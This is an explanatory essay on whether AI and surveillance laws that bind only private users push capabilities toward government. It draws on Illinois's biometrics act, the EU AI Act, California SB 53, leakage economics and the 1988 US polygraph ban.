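# Does regulating only private users of AI push risky capabilities toward the state?

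## Which AI rules bind companies but not government?

Laws on AI and surveillance technology often treat government and private users differently. Some restrict companies but leave police, intelligence services or armies free to use the same tools. A private-only rule is one that restricts companies or individuals but leaves government users wholly or largely outside its scope. One worry is that such rules do little to remove a risky capability from the world, because the technology still exists, its sellers still need customers, and government is the one large customer the rule does not restrict.

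A clear example is the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), which the Illinois General Assembly passed in response to large companies' trials of finger-scan payment at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias in Chicago and elsewhere in the state. Under the act, a store that wants to scan its customers' faces must first tell each of them in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and must get a written release. A customer can sue a store that skips these steps for at least $1,000 per violation if the store was negligent and at least $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly.

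None of this applies to a city police department that runs the same software on the same street. AI law calls the firm that builds and supplies the software the provider, and calls those who use it, here the store and the police department, deployers. Because the act creates a legal risk for the store but not for the police, a provider that sells to both would have a reason to spend less time selling to shops and more selling to the police.

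### Growth, cause and oversight

That account is plausible, but it needs separate evidence for each of three claims: that government use of the capability grows, that the rule on private users causes the growth, and that oversight is weaker afterwards.

Growth is the easiest to check because government purchases are usually recorded in tenders, contracts and budget lines. Counting contracts is still a crude measure, since a contract does not show how often officers run a search, and intelligence services publish little about what they buy.

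Causation is much harder to establish, because the police might have bought the software anyway. Face recognition became cheaper and more accurate while legislators were writing rules about it, so a count of police searches before and after a rule is weak evidence of the rule's effect. Displacement is growth in government use that would not have happened without the restriction on private use. To estimate it, a researcher needs a comparison, such as a similar state that never passed the rule or a similar product that the rule does not cover. Failing that, dated records of decisions can help, such as a vendor's internal plan to drop its retail customers and hire a police sales team because of a new law.

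The leakage rate expresses displacement as a share of what the rule achieved on the private side:

leakage rate = additional government use caused by the rule ÷ private use removed by the rule

An invented example shows how much a comparison with a state that lacks the rule matters. Suppose stores in one state run 10,000 face searches a month, and a new rule reduces that to zero. Over the next two years, police searches there rise from 2,000 a month to 5,000. In a neighbouring state without the rule, store searches stay level and police searches rise from 2,000 a month to 4,500. This suggests that 2,500 of the 3,000 extra police searches in the first state would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 500 are displacement, a leakage rate of 5% of the original 10,000 store searches. Without the comparison, all 3,000 would be counted as displacement, and the leakage rate would appear to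 be 30%.

Even a sound estimate of this kind would count every search equally, whether a store is looking for a known shoplifter or a police unit is identifying people at a demonstration. A low leakage rate can therefore still be a bad result if the few uses that move are the dangerous ones. The rate can also be negative if a provider goes bankrupt without its retail customers, because the police then lose the product too.

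Private use that stops in one place may continue elsewhere in the private sector rather than move to government. The Illinois act exempts financial institutions covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law with its own privacy rules. Some scanning could therefore continue at banks after it had stopped at grocery stores, and a researcher who looked only at stores and police departments would miss it.

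Whether oversight has been lost depends on the baseline. A police department outside the Illinois act seems less controlled than a store that obeys it, because the department doesn't have to give written notice or get a release and can't be sued under the act. But the legislators wrote in their findings that state law on biometrics was limited before 2008, and a shopper whose face a store scanned in 2007 had little protection either. If scanning moves from an almost unregulated store to a police department that answers to courts, a city council and a public records law, oversight of that scanning may have improved. Showing a loss requires following a particular use and asking who could find out about it, who could complain and who could stop it, before and after the rule.

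Any of these claims can be true without the others, and the remedy depends on which are true. Police use may grow for reasons unrelated to the private rule, in which case repealing the rule would bring back private scanning without changing police use. Legislators may also displace a capability on purpose because they want only public officials to have it. They might then be content with a high leakage rate, provided that the officials are under control. And government use may be badly supervised even if no searches have moved there from the private sector, which would be a good argument for regulating government but not against regulating companies.

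### Four ways to leave government out

Lawmakers can write an exemption for government in at least four ways, and some statutes combine them.

The plainest way to exempt government is to impose the duties on private entities alone. In the Biometric Information Privacy Act, the Illinois General Assembly defined a "private entity" as any individual, partnership, corporation, association or other group, but excluded state and local agencies, courts, court clerks and judges. Coverage depends on who the user is, so a police department is outside the act even when it scans faces for a routine purpose such as letting employees into a building.

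A purpose exemption, by contrast, depends on what a system is used for, whoever uses it. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity involved. The exemption can therefore cover a private arms manufacturer but generally not a tax office. It is harder to apply to dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military or security uses. A program that searches video for a particular face works equally well for a border force, an intelligence service or a football stadium, so someone has to decide which purpose counts.

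A contractor exemption covers private firms while they work for a government body. The Illinois act also has one: it does not apply to a contractor, subcontractor or agent of a state agency or local government "when working for that State agency or local unit of government". Because the exemption applies only during that work, a company can be covered by the act when it serves a shopping centre and exempt when it serves the county sheriff, even if it uses the same database for both. Of the four exemptions, this one gives a company the most direct reason to look for public customers, because the company can keep operating the system itself and only has to change its client.

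The fourth way, which is harder to notice, is to exclude some government activity from the definition of the risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, does this for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Developers of these models with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

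A company that sells to the Pentagon still has to publish its plan and report serious incidents. But the plan need not cover harm that arises from what federal agencies lawfully do with the model, so it could discuss criminals and rogue software in detail and leave out that harm entirely. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity, and it does not mention state or local agencies.

Legislators added the federal exclusion by amendment. A California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists it among several new exemptions, along with one for publicly available information. Their reason is less clear. US states have little power to regulate the federal government, so the clause may reflect constitutional caution as much as any wish to exempt the military.

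### Laws that bind government more tightly

Many AI statutes bind government rather than companies, so these examples don't show that AI law generally favours government. *Government Use of AI*, a survey by the law school of Washington University in St. Louis, lists 17 statutes from 14 US states, most of them about how public bodies use AI.

Connecticut prohibits state agencies from using AI systems that discriminate unlawfully and requires privacy terms in state contracts. California agencies must assess a system's risks before deploying it and must submit contracts for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) for review. Maryland agencies must carry out impact assessments and report publicly on high-risk systems. New York requires an assessment before deployment and prohibits automated decisions about public benefits without human oversight. These laws do not impose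 the same duties on private companies that use the same software for their own business.

Many public-sector AI bills contain no binding requirements and call only for reports, pilot projects or task forces, according to WashU Law. Even a binding duty to assess one's own system is a different kind of control from the Illinois act, which lets an aggrieved member of the public sue a company. So the existence of a government AI law does not show that government faces stricter rules than companies do. Showing that would require comparing the rules for a company and an agency on the same use in the same place, such as face recognition in a public square.

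Texas nearly reverses the Illinois approach on one practice. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149), passed in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, forbids government entities, but not private companies, to use AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics in ways that lead to unjustified or harmful treatment. Other prohibitions in the act, such as the one on building AI systems to encourage self-harm, apply to private developers and deployers, so the same statute can be stricter on government for one practice and on companies for another.

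The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in 2024, also binds government more tightly than companies. Countries that join must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, which is the opposite of the Illinois approach to contractors. For other private actors, countries can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take other suitable measures against the risks. However, the treaty does not cover national defence, and countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security interests.

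AI rules vary too much across government to treat it as a single category. A growing number apply to the civilian agencies that pay benefits and issue permits, but far fewer apply to security bodies. Whether police are covered depends on the law. The Illinois act leaves them out, while the EU's act exempts national security but not ordinary law enforcement.

Rules that apply only to companies can push a use of AI toward government only if they actually restrict that use, and some may not bind even the companies. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies and similar documents,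 which companies can ignore with fewer consequences, so they seem unlikely to drive much business toward government.

Schwab and colleagues found that where binding duties existed, they fell mostly on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that were already supervised, and hardly ever on model developers. A public agency can also be a deployer or purchaser, so whether a duty binds only private users depends on the definitions in each law.

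### Buterin's argument

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is probably the best-known person to have pressed the point about exemptions. In his January essay *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) considered what regulation to support if dangerous AI were perhaps five years away. One reason he gave for caution was that a military is the most likely cause of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Citing the past half-century of biosecurity, he argued that militaries are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. He also expected governments to exempt their own armed forces, and companies that work closely with them, from AI safety rules as a matter of course.

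Buterin returned to the theme that August in a post on X. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025), he expected the greatest risks to come from militaries and other powerful bodies that can exempt themselves from the safety rules everyone else has to follow.

Vitalik Buterin's 2026 version is known through paraphrases in the cryptocurrency press. A PANews report of 13 March 2026, republished by the exchange MEXC, covered his unease about the Future of Life Institute, which had turned to political campaigning after he gave it a large sum in cryptocurrency. He feared that such campaigns lead to coercive and fragile solutions, and he observed that rules on dangerous technologies often exempt national security agencies, themselves a major source of risk. *Vitalik calls out double standards in AI safety regulation dilemma*, an article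 from the news site Cryptopolitan, links the two ideas more directly, saying that safety rules become fragile if they inevitably exempt national security organisations. Neither report explains what "fragile" means. He may have meant that companies and other countries will not respect rules that the strongest actors don't have to follow, or that the exemption will widen until little of the rule remains.

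The argument holds up well as a prediction about militaries, because none of the laws above binds a national army. The EU's act and the Council of Europe's treaty explicitly exclude defence, and California excluded lawful federal activity. The state laws on government AI don't contradict this, since they apply to state and local bodies.

But Buterin's argument is mainly about coverage. A safety rule that misses the most dangerous user is a poor one even if it pushes no capabilities toward that user. His proposed remedies fit this reading. He favoured legal liability for harm as a first step, but conceded that it does not solve the problem of militaries and other "above-the-law" actors. If something stronger proved necessary, he preferred a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international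 bodies, at least one of them without military ties, signed a new authorisation every week. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could keep one country's military machines running while the rest stood idle.

Only the remark about corporations that cooperate closely with the military comes close to a claim that risky capabilities move toward the state. If the exemption also covers those corporations, a company that dislikes the rules has a reason to start cooperating closely with the military.

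## How could a rule on companies move a capability to government?

A rule that stops companies from selling a capability to private customers could increase government use of it through prices, through companies' choices about whom to sell to, or through the wording of the government exemption. The most developed economic research on this problem is about pollution control, where rules often cover only some polluters.

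### Leakage in pollution control

Fowlie (2007), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, modelled an electricity market in which only some power plants must pay for their carbon emissions. This raises their costs, so exempt plants win customers from them, generate more power and emit more. Economists call these extra emissions "leakage". In a simulation of California's market, a rule covering every plant cut emissions by 9 to 10%, while one exempting out-of-state plants cut them by only about 3%. For every 100 tons the regulated plants cut, exempt plants emitted an extra 62 to 65. In the journal version, Fowlie (2009) estimated that the partial rule cost more than twice as much per ton as the full rule.

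Leakage also depends on how the regulated firms comply. *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation* (Ritz, 2009) estimated that leakage for European steel would be around 75% if firms cut emissions only by making less steel, but could drop to 25 or 30% if they also cut emissions per ton by about a fifth. Private-only rules on AI similarly differ in how companies can comply. A store that can comply by handing out release forms may keep scanning faces, so its vendor loses less business than it would under a ban.

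The exempt power plants in Fowlie's model, though, grow by taking customers from the regulated plants. A police department can't grow that way, because it doesn't sell face searches to grocery stores. It is more like a factory that burns coal in a country without a carbon price. When a carbon rule elsewhere reduces demand for coal, coal gets cheaper and the factory burns more. Ritz lists this as a source of leakage separate from competition between sellers.

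### Lower prices for the remaining buyer

If stores stop buying face recognition searches, the vendor has spare capacity and may cut its price. A police department that had been limiting its searches to save money may then run more of them.

How much use moves depends on three quantities. The price elasticity of government demand, e, is the percentage by which government use rises when the price falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which suppliers cut back when the price falls by 1%. The government's share of all use before the rule is g. For a small cut in private demand, with the remaining private demand held fixed:

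leakage rate = (e × g) ÷ (s + e × g)

An example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a market has 100 searches, 40 of them by government, so g is 0.4. Suppose also that e is 0.5 and s is 1, and that a rule removes one private search. The price then falls until government has taken up that search or suppliers have stopped offering it. Each 1% fall in the price adds 0.5% of 40, or 0.2 searches, to government use and cuts supply by 1% of 100, or one search. Government therefore picks up 0.2 of every 1.2 searches removed from private use, a leakage rate of about 17%.

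If supply is less flexible, with s at 0.2, each 1% fall in price takes only 0.2 searches off the market, and the leakage rate is 50%. If supply is very elastic, with s at 20, the rate is about 1%, because suppliers cut back before the price falls far enough for the police to buy many more searches.

Private buyers outside the rule, such as the banks that the Illinois act exempts, would also buy more if the price fell. If s were 1 and all the remaining private customers had the same elasticity as government, government's added searches would equal about 13% of those lost to the rule, rather than 17%.

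A much larger model shows the same pattern. Carbone, in *Linking Numerical and Analytical Models of Carbon Leakage*, simulated a carbon tax that applied only to electricity generation. Other sectors offset 2.1% of the emissions reduction when fuel supply was perfectly elastic, 9.5% in the central case and 17.4% when supply was fixed. The simple formula gives 100% in that last case, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

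The elasticity of AI supply depends on what is scarce. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing, so this channel should be weak for ordinary software. But running a large model takes chips and electricity, which nobody can add quickly. A sudden drop in private demand could make computing cheaper for government until chip makers and data-centre builders scaled back their plans.

Research on oil makes the same distinction between the short and the long run. In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derived a mirror-image formula for closing oil wells, in which rival producers replace about half the lost oil if supply and demand respond equally strongly to price. They recommend using long-run elasticities, which can be much larger than short-run ones, which are often indistinguishable from zero. They also point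 out that estimates of leakage usually rest on models because nobody can see which producer replaced a particular missing barrel. Estimates for face searches face the same problem, since nobody can see who replaced a particular missing search.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models was just above 1. The estimate is preliminary and uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Using 1 instead of 0.5 in the formula, with s at 1, raises the leakage rate from 17% to 29%. But the estimate is for the market in general, and public agencies may respond more slowly because they buy through tenders and annual budgets.

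A fall in the price agencies pay would also be weak evidence of displacement. In a later version of the study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that the price of a given level of AI capability had fallen roughly a thousandfold. If a police department pays less after a private-only rule takes effect, that general fall in prices is probably the main reason.

### Selling to whoever is exempt

A vendor can also shift its sales to government without changing its price. A small company that has lost its retail customers might send its sales team to police departments, offer free trials and add the features that officers ask for. Agencies would then buy the product for the first time.

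One objection is that a company that could profit from selling to police departments would already be doing so. Losing shops as customers would lead it to sell to more government agencies only if it had lacked the resources to serve both, such as sales staff, investors' money or managers' attention. That is more plausible for a start-up than for Microsoft, which can afford separate sales teams for companies and governments.

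Selling to government can also be slow. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud. A start-up that has just lost most of its income may not last that long.

A contractor exemption like the one in the Illinois act can also give a company legal protection beyond its government work. If the company keeps one face database for all its customers, a lawsuit over that database threatens the whole product, and a government contract might help the company defend all of it. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, has pointed to its government work when defending itself in Illinois.

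A contract that protects a company from the rule in this way is worth more to it than the fee. Companies will therefore probably accept small or heavily discounted contracts, and their lawyers will cite them in court. Judges decide how far the protection extends. If they read "when working for" narrowly, the exemption covers the searches the company runs for a county sheriff but not the millions of faces it collected before the sheriff signed.

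A government exemption can also preserve a capability without moving it. Suppose police run 2,000 searches a month both before and after the rule, on a product that would have disappeared without its government contracts. The exemption has kept the product available, which may matter a great deal, but it hasn't displaced the capability to government, because police use hasn't grown.

### Engineers and computing power

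A ban on a private use of AI frees the people and machines working on it, and some governments want both. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of January 2026, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, ordered the use of special hiring and pay powers to bring in technical staff faster, and promised substantial spending on access to computing power (Department of War, 2026). If a rule that covered only private users put face recognition engineers out of work, they could go to work for the department or one of its contractors.

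However, some rules would have the opposite effect. Carbone's simulation partly tested an idea from the economists Fullerton, Karney and Baylis. They argued that an industry under a carbon tax may replace fuel with labour and capital drawn from exempt industries, which then shrink and pollute less. Some versions of Carbone's model produced this negative leakage, as low as −8.5%, although positive leakage was much more common.

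Whether an AI rule moves engineers toward government probably depends on whether it bans an activity or adds work to it. A ban frees engineers to work elsewhere, including for the government, but a duty to test models, document them and report incidents creates work for engineers who might otherwise have joined a defence laboratory. California's SB 53 adds work, though it probably occupies too few people at each company to affect the Pentagon's hiring.

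Engineers' moves between employers are easier to trace than a price effect because their employment histories are often public. A researcher could check whether people who left a restricted business went to government, contractors, or an unrelated company that paid better.

### Government as the only buyer

If a rule removes every private customer, government becomes the only buyer, or monopsonist. In standard economic theory, a monopsonist pushes the price down by buying less than competing buyers would. So government use could fall even as government gained more control over the product.

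That control could matter most in contract terms. Many AI companies prohibit certain applications in their usage policies, whoever the customer is. The Department of War's strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days to add standard wording permitting "any lawful use" to the department's contracts for AI services.

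The department is making this demand in a market full of private buyers, so government can press for its own terms even when it isn't the only customer. But a vendor with plenty of private income can afford to refuse those terms, while one that has just lost its private market probably can't. A private-only rule could therefore remove the vendor's usage policy as a check on government, even if government ran no more searches than before.

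*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) goes further and predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified national security track, with different data and different rules. Even if that prediction is right, it would not show that private-only rules push capabilities toward the state, because Grogan attributes the split mainly to governments' habit of taking control of strategic technologies, which they would do whether or not private users were restricted.

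### Why software can behave differently

The worked examples above assume that the price falls when private customers leave. The price may instead rise for products that are expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Suppose a program costs $50 million to develop and nothing to copy, and the company recovers its costs from 100 equally priced licences, 60 sold to private customers and 40 to government. Each licence must bring in $0.5 million. If a rule removes the 60 private licences, each of the remaining 40 must bring in $1.25 million.

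Government may not want 40 licences at that price. If its elasticity stays at 0.5, it buys fewer, so the company has to spread the cost over fewer licences and raise the price again. This continues until government buys 16 licences at about $3.1 million each. Government use has then fallen by 24 licences and private use by 60, a leakage rate of −40%. If government had only the $20 million it was spending before, no price would cover the development cost, and the company would have no reason to build the program.

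In the formula, spreading a fixed cost over fewer customers is equivalent to a supply elasticity of −1, because the price rises by about 1% for each 1% fall in the quantity sold. If e is 0.5 and g is 0.4, a small cut in private demand then gives a leakage rate of −25%.

The result can reverse if the program already exists when the rule takes effect. The company has already spent the $50 million, so it gains from any sale that covers the small cost of serving the customer. It may therefore offer the police a discount rather than charge them more. Government could then get more of the current version but less of the next one, because investors would see that the remaining market was too small to pay for it.

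Large AI models fit this description fairly well. A developer pays for the main training run once per generation, then pays to run the model for as long as people use it. Grogan gives estimates of $60 million to $100 million for training GPT-4 and about $500 million for its 2025 successor, GPT-4.5. A company with fewer customers would have to recover more of that cost from each one.

The Pentagon's AI strategy depends on the commercial market, including the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into AI. The strategy also makes a vendor's ability to deploy its latest models within 30 days of their public release a primary criterion for future purchases. That standard works only if companies keep releasing models to the public. A civilian rule that delayed a release by six months would also delay the start of the 30-day period.

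Two things weaken the argument from lost scale. First, some governments can pay the whole development cost themselves. A $50 million bill might be impossible for a city police department but minor for a large defence ministry, so lost scale would hold back the police much more than the armed forces. Second, developers let anyone download the weights of some models, which are the numbers that make a trained model work. Demirer and colleagues found that these models were about 90% cheaper than comparable closed ones. Grogan points out that a government that holds the weights doesn't depend on the vendor's policies or finances. It could keep using the model after the developer went out of business, although somebody would still have to pay for the next one.

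### The case that civilian rules reach defence anyway

Many people in defence worry about the reverse of displacement. Cheverton (2025) argued in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, a June report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that defence exemptions are "porous" because so much AI is dual-use. On this view, rules that formally exempt the military can still reduce the AI available to it.

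Military systems are increasingly built on general-purpose models, so a rule that changes those models also changes the military product. Privacy and copyright law could limit the data available for training, and antitrust cases could break up suppliers. Cheverton also worries about restrictions on AI in policing and domestic security, because defence agencies want similar tools for counterterrorism and covert surveillance. With fewer police customers, those tools could cost more, which is the lost-scale argument with public bodies as the lost customers.

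Civilian rules could also add costs for someone in the supply chain, and some could create security risks. For example, a register of AI models might exempt a secret military tool but list the commercial model it is built on, which would help an adversary who gained access to the register.

Courts could narrow an exemption too. Cheverton accepts that the law of armed conflict, rather than domestic legislation, governs AI in military operations. Outside those operations, though, judges may have to decide whether civilian law applies to a defence agency or its supplier, and who is liable when a system causes harm. A contractor that can't predict how they will rule may charge more for the risk or stay out of the market.

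The report is more useful as a list of mechanisms than as evidence that they are large. Cheverton compares regulations and identifies possible consequences but doesn't measure a price increase or document a tool that a military lost. PrimerAI, an AI company with defence customers, sponsored the report, and Cheverton's main recommendation is that the defence community should take part in debates about civilian rules. Some of the effects in the report would help defence, which could save time and money by adopting civilian technical standards and risk-assessment tools.

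The disagreement over the displacement argument arises partly because people have different kinds of rule in mind. Most of Cheverton's examples are rules on how companies build and supply AI, such as limits on training data. These rules affect a model before anyone buys it, so a military buyer also gets the restricted version unless the developer makes a separate one. Displacement is more plausible under a rule about who may use a finished product. For example, a ban on face scanning in shops leaves the vendor free to build the same database and sell searches to the police.

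### Signs that would separate the two views

The two views predict different things about the same product after a rule closes its private market.

| What to check | If use is moving to government | If government is losing scale |
|---|---|---|
| Price that agencies pay | Falls faster than for similar products outside the rule | Falls more slowly, or rises |
| Government customers | More agencies buy for the first time | Agencies cancel or buy fewer licences |
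| New versions | Continue, with more features for public agencies | Come out less often, or stop |
| The vendor's engineers | Move to government projects | Leave for unrelated work |
| Who pays for development | The vendor, out of government sales | Government directly, or nobody |

Every row needs a comparison with a product or place that the rule doesn't affect. The Department of War reported in 2026 that more than 1.6 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, in the first six months, when businesses were free to buy similar models.

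Contract terms are harder to interpret. A vendor that drops its limits on military use soon after losing its private customers has probably lost bargaining power, but a vendor with a thriving private business may drop them just as readily to win a large contract. The vendor's records of the negotiation would be more informative than the contract.

A study's findings also depend on how long it runs. A vendor that has already paid to develop its product may offer the police discounts in the first year, then abandon the next version in the third. A 12-month study would then find displacement, while a five-year study might find that government had ended up with less of the capability.

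## What happened when lie detectors, wiretaps and spyware were closed to private buyers?

Lie detectors have a much longer record than any AI product. Congress closed most of the private market for them in 1988 but let government keep using them, so there are decades of federal testing to study. Wiretaps and spyware are less direct tests because the 1968 law that banned most private wiretapping also gave police a new power to tap phones, and spyware makers never had much of a lawful private market to lose.

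### The lie detector ban

A polygraph, the usual kind of lie detector, records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The theory is that people react differently when they lie.

By the mid-1980s, American employers were running about two million polygraph tests a year, according to Cullen (1990), in *The Specific Incident Exemption of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act*. This rough figure comes from a senator's opening statement at a 1986 hearing. An earlier estimate put the number of people tested in 1974 at 300,000. Employers mostly wanted to catch thieves and avoid hiring them, but some examiners also asked about other subjects. The Coors brewery's questions included "Are you a Communist?" and how much employees owed on their homes.

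The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* has barred most private employers since 27 December 1988 from asking workers or applicants to take a lie detector test, using the results of one, or punishing anyone for refusing. A company investigating a particular theft may still ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to the missing property and the company has reasonable grounds to suspect them. Security firms and drug companies may test some applicants. The Department of Labor can fine an employer up to $26,262 for a violation, and workers can sue.

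The act does not apply to federal, state or local government as an employer. The Labor Department's rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991), limit this exemption to a public body's tests of its own employees. It is narrower than the exemption for contractors in the Illinois biometrics law, because a private company can't keep testing its workers by winning a government contract. The federal government may, however, test certain contractors' staff itself, for example in counterintelligence work for the Pentagon.

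The rules also prevent employers from moving their lie detector tests to the police. In some places, police examiners would test a company's employees if the company covered the cost. An employer who pays for this now breaks the law. Police can still test a suspected employee in their own investigation, and the employer can provide a room but can't receive the results.

### What happened to private testing

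Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, estimated that the ban would end 85% of the polygraph tests then being given. The estimate was published within a year of the ban taking effect, so it was closer to a forecast than a count. It would have been hard to check later because employers who can still test don't have to report how often they do, according to the Department of Labor's *Employment Law Guide*. If the 85% and the figure of two million private tests a year are both about right, the act ended about 1.7 million tests a year and left about 300,000.

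Cross reported that employers were considering more background and reference checks, pre-recorded telephone interviews and written honesty tests. The act covers mechanical and electrical devices, so a written questionnaire about stealing remained legal. At least some of the demand for polygraphs probably moved to these private substitutes.

Cullen counted 41 states that had their own polygraph regulations before the federal act. Some employers avoided these regulations by testing their workers in a neighbouring state with weaker rules, which was one reason for a national law.

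### Federal testing before and after

The Pentagon published the most useful counts. They are easiest to compare without the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, because the later reports to Congress leave it out.

| Year | Pentagon polygraph tests, excluding the NSA |
|---|---|
| 1982 | about 8,600 |
| Fiscal 1997 | 11,331 |
| Fiscal 2002 | 11,566 |
| 2011 | 24,206 |

The first figure is an estimate from *Results of the OTA Survey of Federal Government Polygraph Testing*, by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress. The survey counted 18,301 Pentagon tests in 1982, and the NSA's share of the federal total implies that the NSA ran roughly 9,700 of them. The 1997 figure is from the Department of Defense, and the comparison of 2002 with 2011 is from the Federation of American Scientists. The last three figures also exclude the National Reconnaissance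 Office, which runs spy satellites.

Testing rose by about a third between 1982 and 1997, then barely changed for five years. It more than doubled over the following nine years, but that increase began more than a decade after the ban. If the ban had pushed testing into the Pentagon, the large increase should have come in the early 1990s, when private examiners had just lost most of their customers.

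The ban may have had a smaller early effect. The Pentagon ran about 2,700 more tests in 1997 than in 1982, and the table doesn't show whether that increase came before or after 1988. Even if the ban caused all of it, 2,700 is less than 0.2% of 1.7 million.

The NSA used polygraphs much as private employers had, mainly to screen job applicants. It ran 10,824 tests in 2011, only about a tenth more than in 1982.

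Federal polygraph testing had also been growing before the ban. The Office of Technology Assessment found 6,946 tests in 1973 and 22,597 in 1982, not counting the CIA, which kept its figures secret. The office concluded that the administration's new policies and draft Pentagon rules in 1983 would together authorise "substantially expanded use" of polygraphs, especially for screening staff. Any increase between 1982 and 1992 could therefore be a result of these plans, which were made five years before the ban, rather than of the ban itself.

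At about the same time, Congress limited one kind of government lie-detector test. A law of December 1987 allowed the Pentagon 10,000 counterintelligence screening tests a year, falling to 5,000 from fiscal 1991. The NSA and several other intelligence programmes were exempt. The cap could have hidden a shift in testing toward the state by stopping the Pentagon from running tests it wanted, but it didn't limit testing in 1997, when the Pentagon used only 2,666 of its 5,000 tests and ran another 4,950 that were exempt.

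### Why federal testing grew later

In February 2001 the FBI arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, for espionage. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Use of Polygraph Examinations in the Department of Justice* (2006), the FBI then began giving polygraph tests to staff in sensitive posts, and its hiring drive after the attacks of 11 September 2001 added many applicants to test. As a result, screening tests rose from 5,016 in fiscal 2002 to 8,904 in fiscal 2005. Over the same three years, tests for criminal and intelligence investigations fell by 30%.

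The number of FBI positions subject to periodic or random polygraph testing rose from about 550 in March 2001 to 18,384 in February 2005. An independent commission set up after the Hanssen case had recommended wider testing. The FBI had begun testing some job applicants in 1985, three years before the ban on private use, but extended testing to all applicants only by 1994.

At the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, polygraph testing grew because Congress required it, first for about 13,000 employees in 1999 and then for about 20,000 a year later (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Lower polygraph prices or a sales campaign by manufacturers would therefore have made little difference.

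In 2012 McClatchy newspapers found that 15 federal agencies were giving polygraph tests to more than 70,000 job applicants and employees a year, according to ClearanceJobs' *In Face of Criticism New Polygraph Policy Underway* (2013). That figure gives a rough ceiling on the leakage rate, the share of lost private use that reappears as extra government use. Even if none of those 70,000 tests would have happened without the ban, the federal leakage rate would be only about 4%, or 70,000 out of 1.7 million private tests. The real rate must be lower, since federal agencies were already running more than 22,000 tests a year in 1982.

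That ceiling leaves out state and local police, who also test recruits. Meesig and Horvath (1995) surveyed police agencies and found that 62% of the large ones and 13% of the small ones tested applicants. Older surveys had put the share at about 19% in 1964 and 44% in 1982, although their samples differed. The 1995 paper's survey began in 1989, in the first year of the ban, so much of the rise probably came before it. Legislation also restricted some police, and was the main reason some large agencies had stopped testing.

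Nobody seems to have counted how many people these police agencies tested, so their share of any leakage is uncertain. But even a 50% leakage rate would require about 850,000 extra government tests a year, far more than police recruitment could account for.

### Did examiners move into government?

Federal agencies employed 209 polygraph examiners in 1982, excluding the CIA, and about 600 in July 2006, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. We might expect such an increase if private examiners who lost their work because of a ban took government jobs.

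However, a department store's polygraph examiner couldn't easily move to a federal job. In 1982 federal agencies required a degree, at least two years of investigative experience and, in nearly every case, a 12-week Army course. The FBI mostly used its own special agents, who ran tests alongside their other work. Former private examiners may have found it easier to join local police forces or take contract work, but confirming this would require an employment history of the profession.

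The makers of polygraph machines are even harder to trace. Federal agencies bought most of their instruments from two private manufacturers, Stoelting and Lafayette, which presumably lost sales when the private market shrank. Public research funding may have helped keep polygraphs available, but it began before the ban. The Army was sponsoring a ten-year project on a new instrument in the early 1980s, and the Pentagon's later research programme was based on the December 1987 law.

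### Why the government kept testing

The politics of the act suggest another reason to doubt that private restrictions drove government use. The American Polygraph Association (1988), which represented examiners and so had an interest in the dispute, described more than 25 years of bills and hearings in which critics alternately attacked government and private testing. The critics won some limits on Pentagon screening but failed to stop it, partly because several spy cases had made polygraphs look useful. Congress then turned to private employers, whom labour unions had long wanted to restrict. On the association's account, the government was exempt because critics of federal testing had already lost that political fight.

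Accuracy doesn't explain the government's exemption well. Congress found little evidence that polygraphs worked for screening applicants or testing staff at random, and somewhat more evidence that they worked for investigating a specific incident. It therefore banned most private screening and kept a narrow exception for investigations. A witness told the Senate that private tests wrongly labelled about 400,000 honest employees as deceptive each year. Yet about two-thirds of the Pentagon's tests in 1997 were for screening, the use with the weaker evidence.

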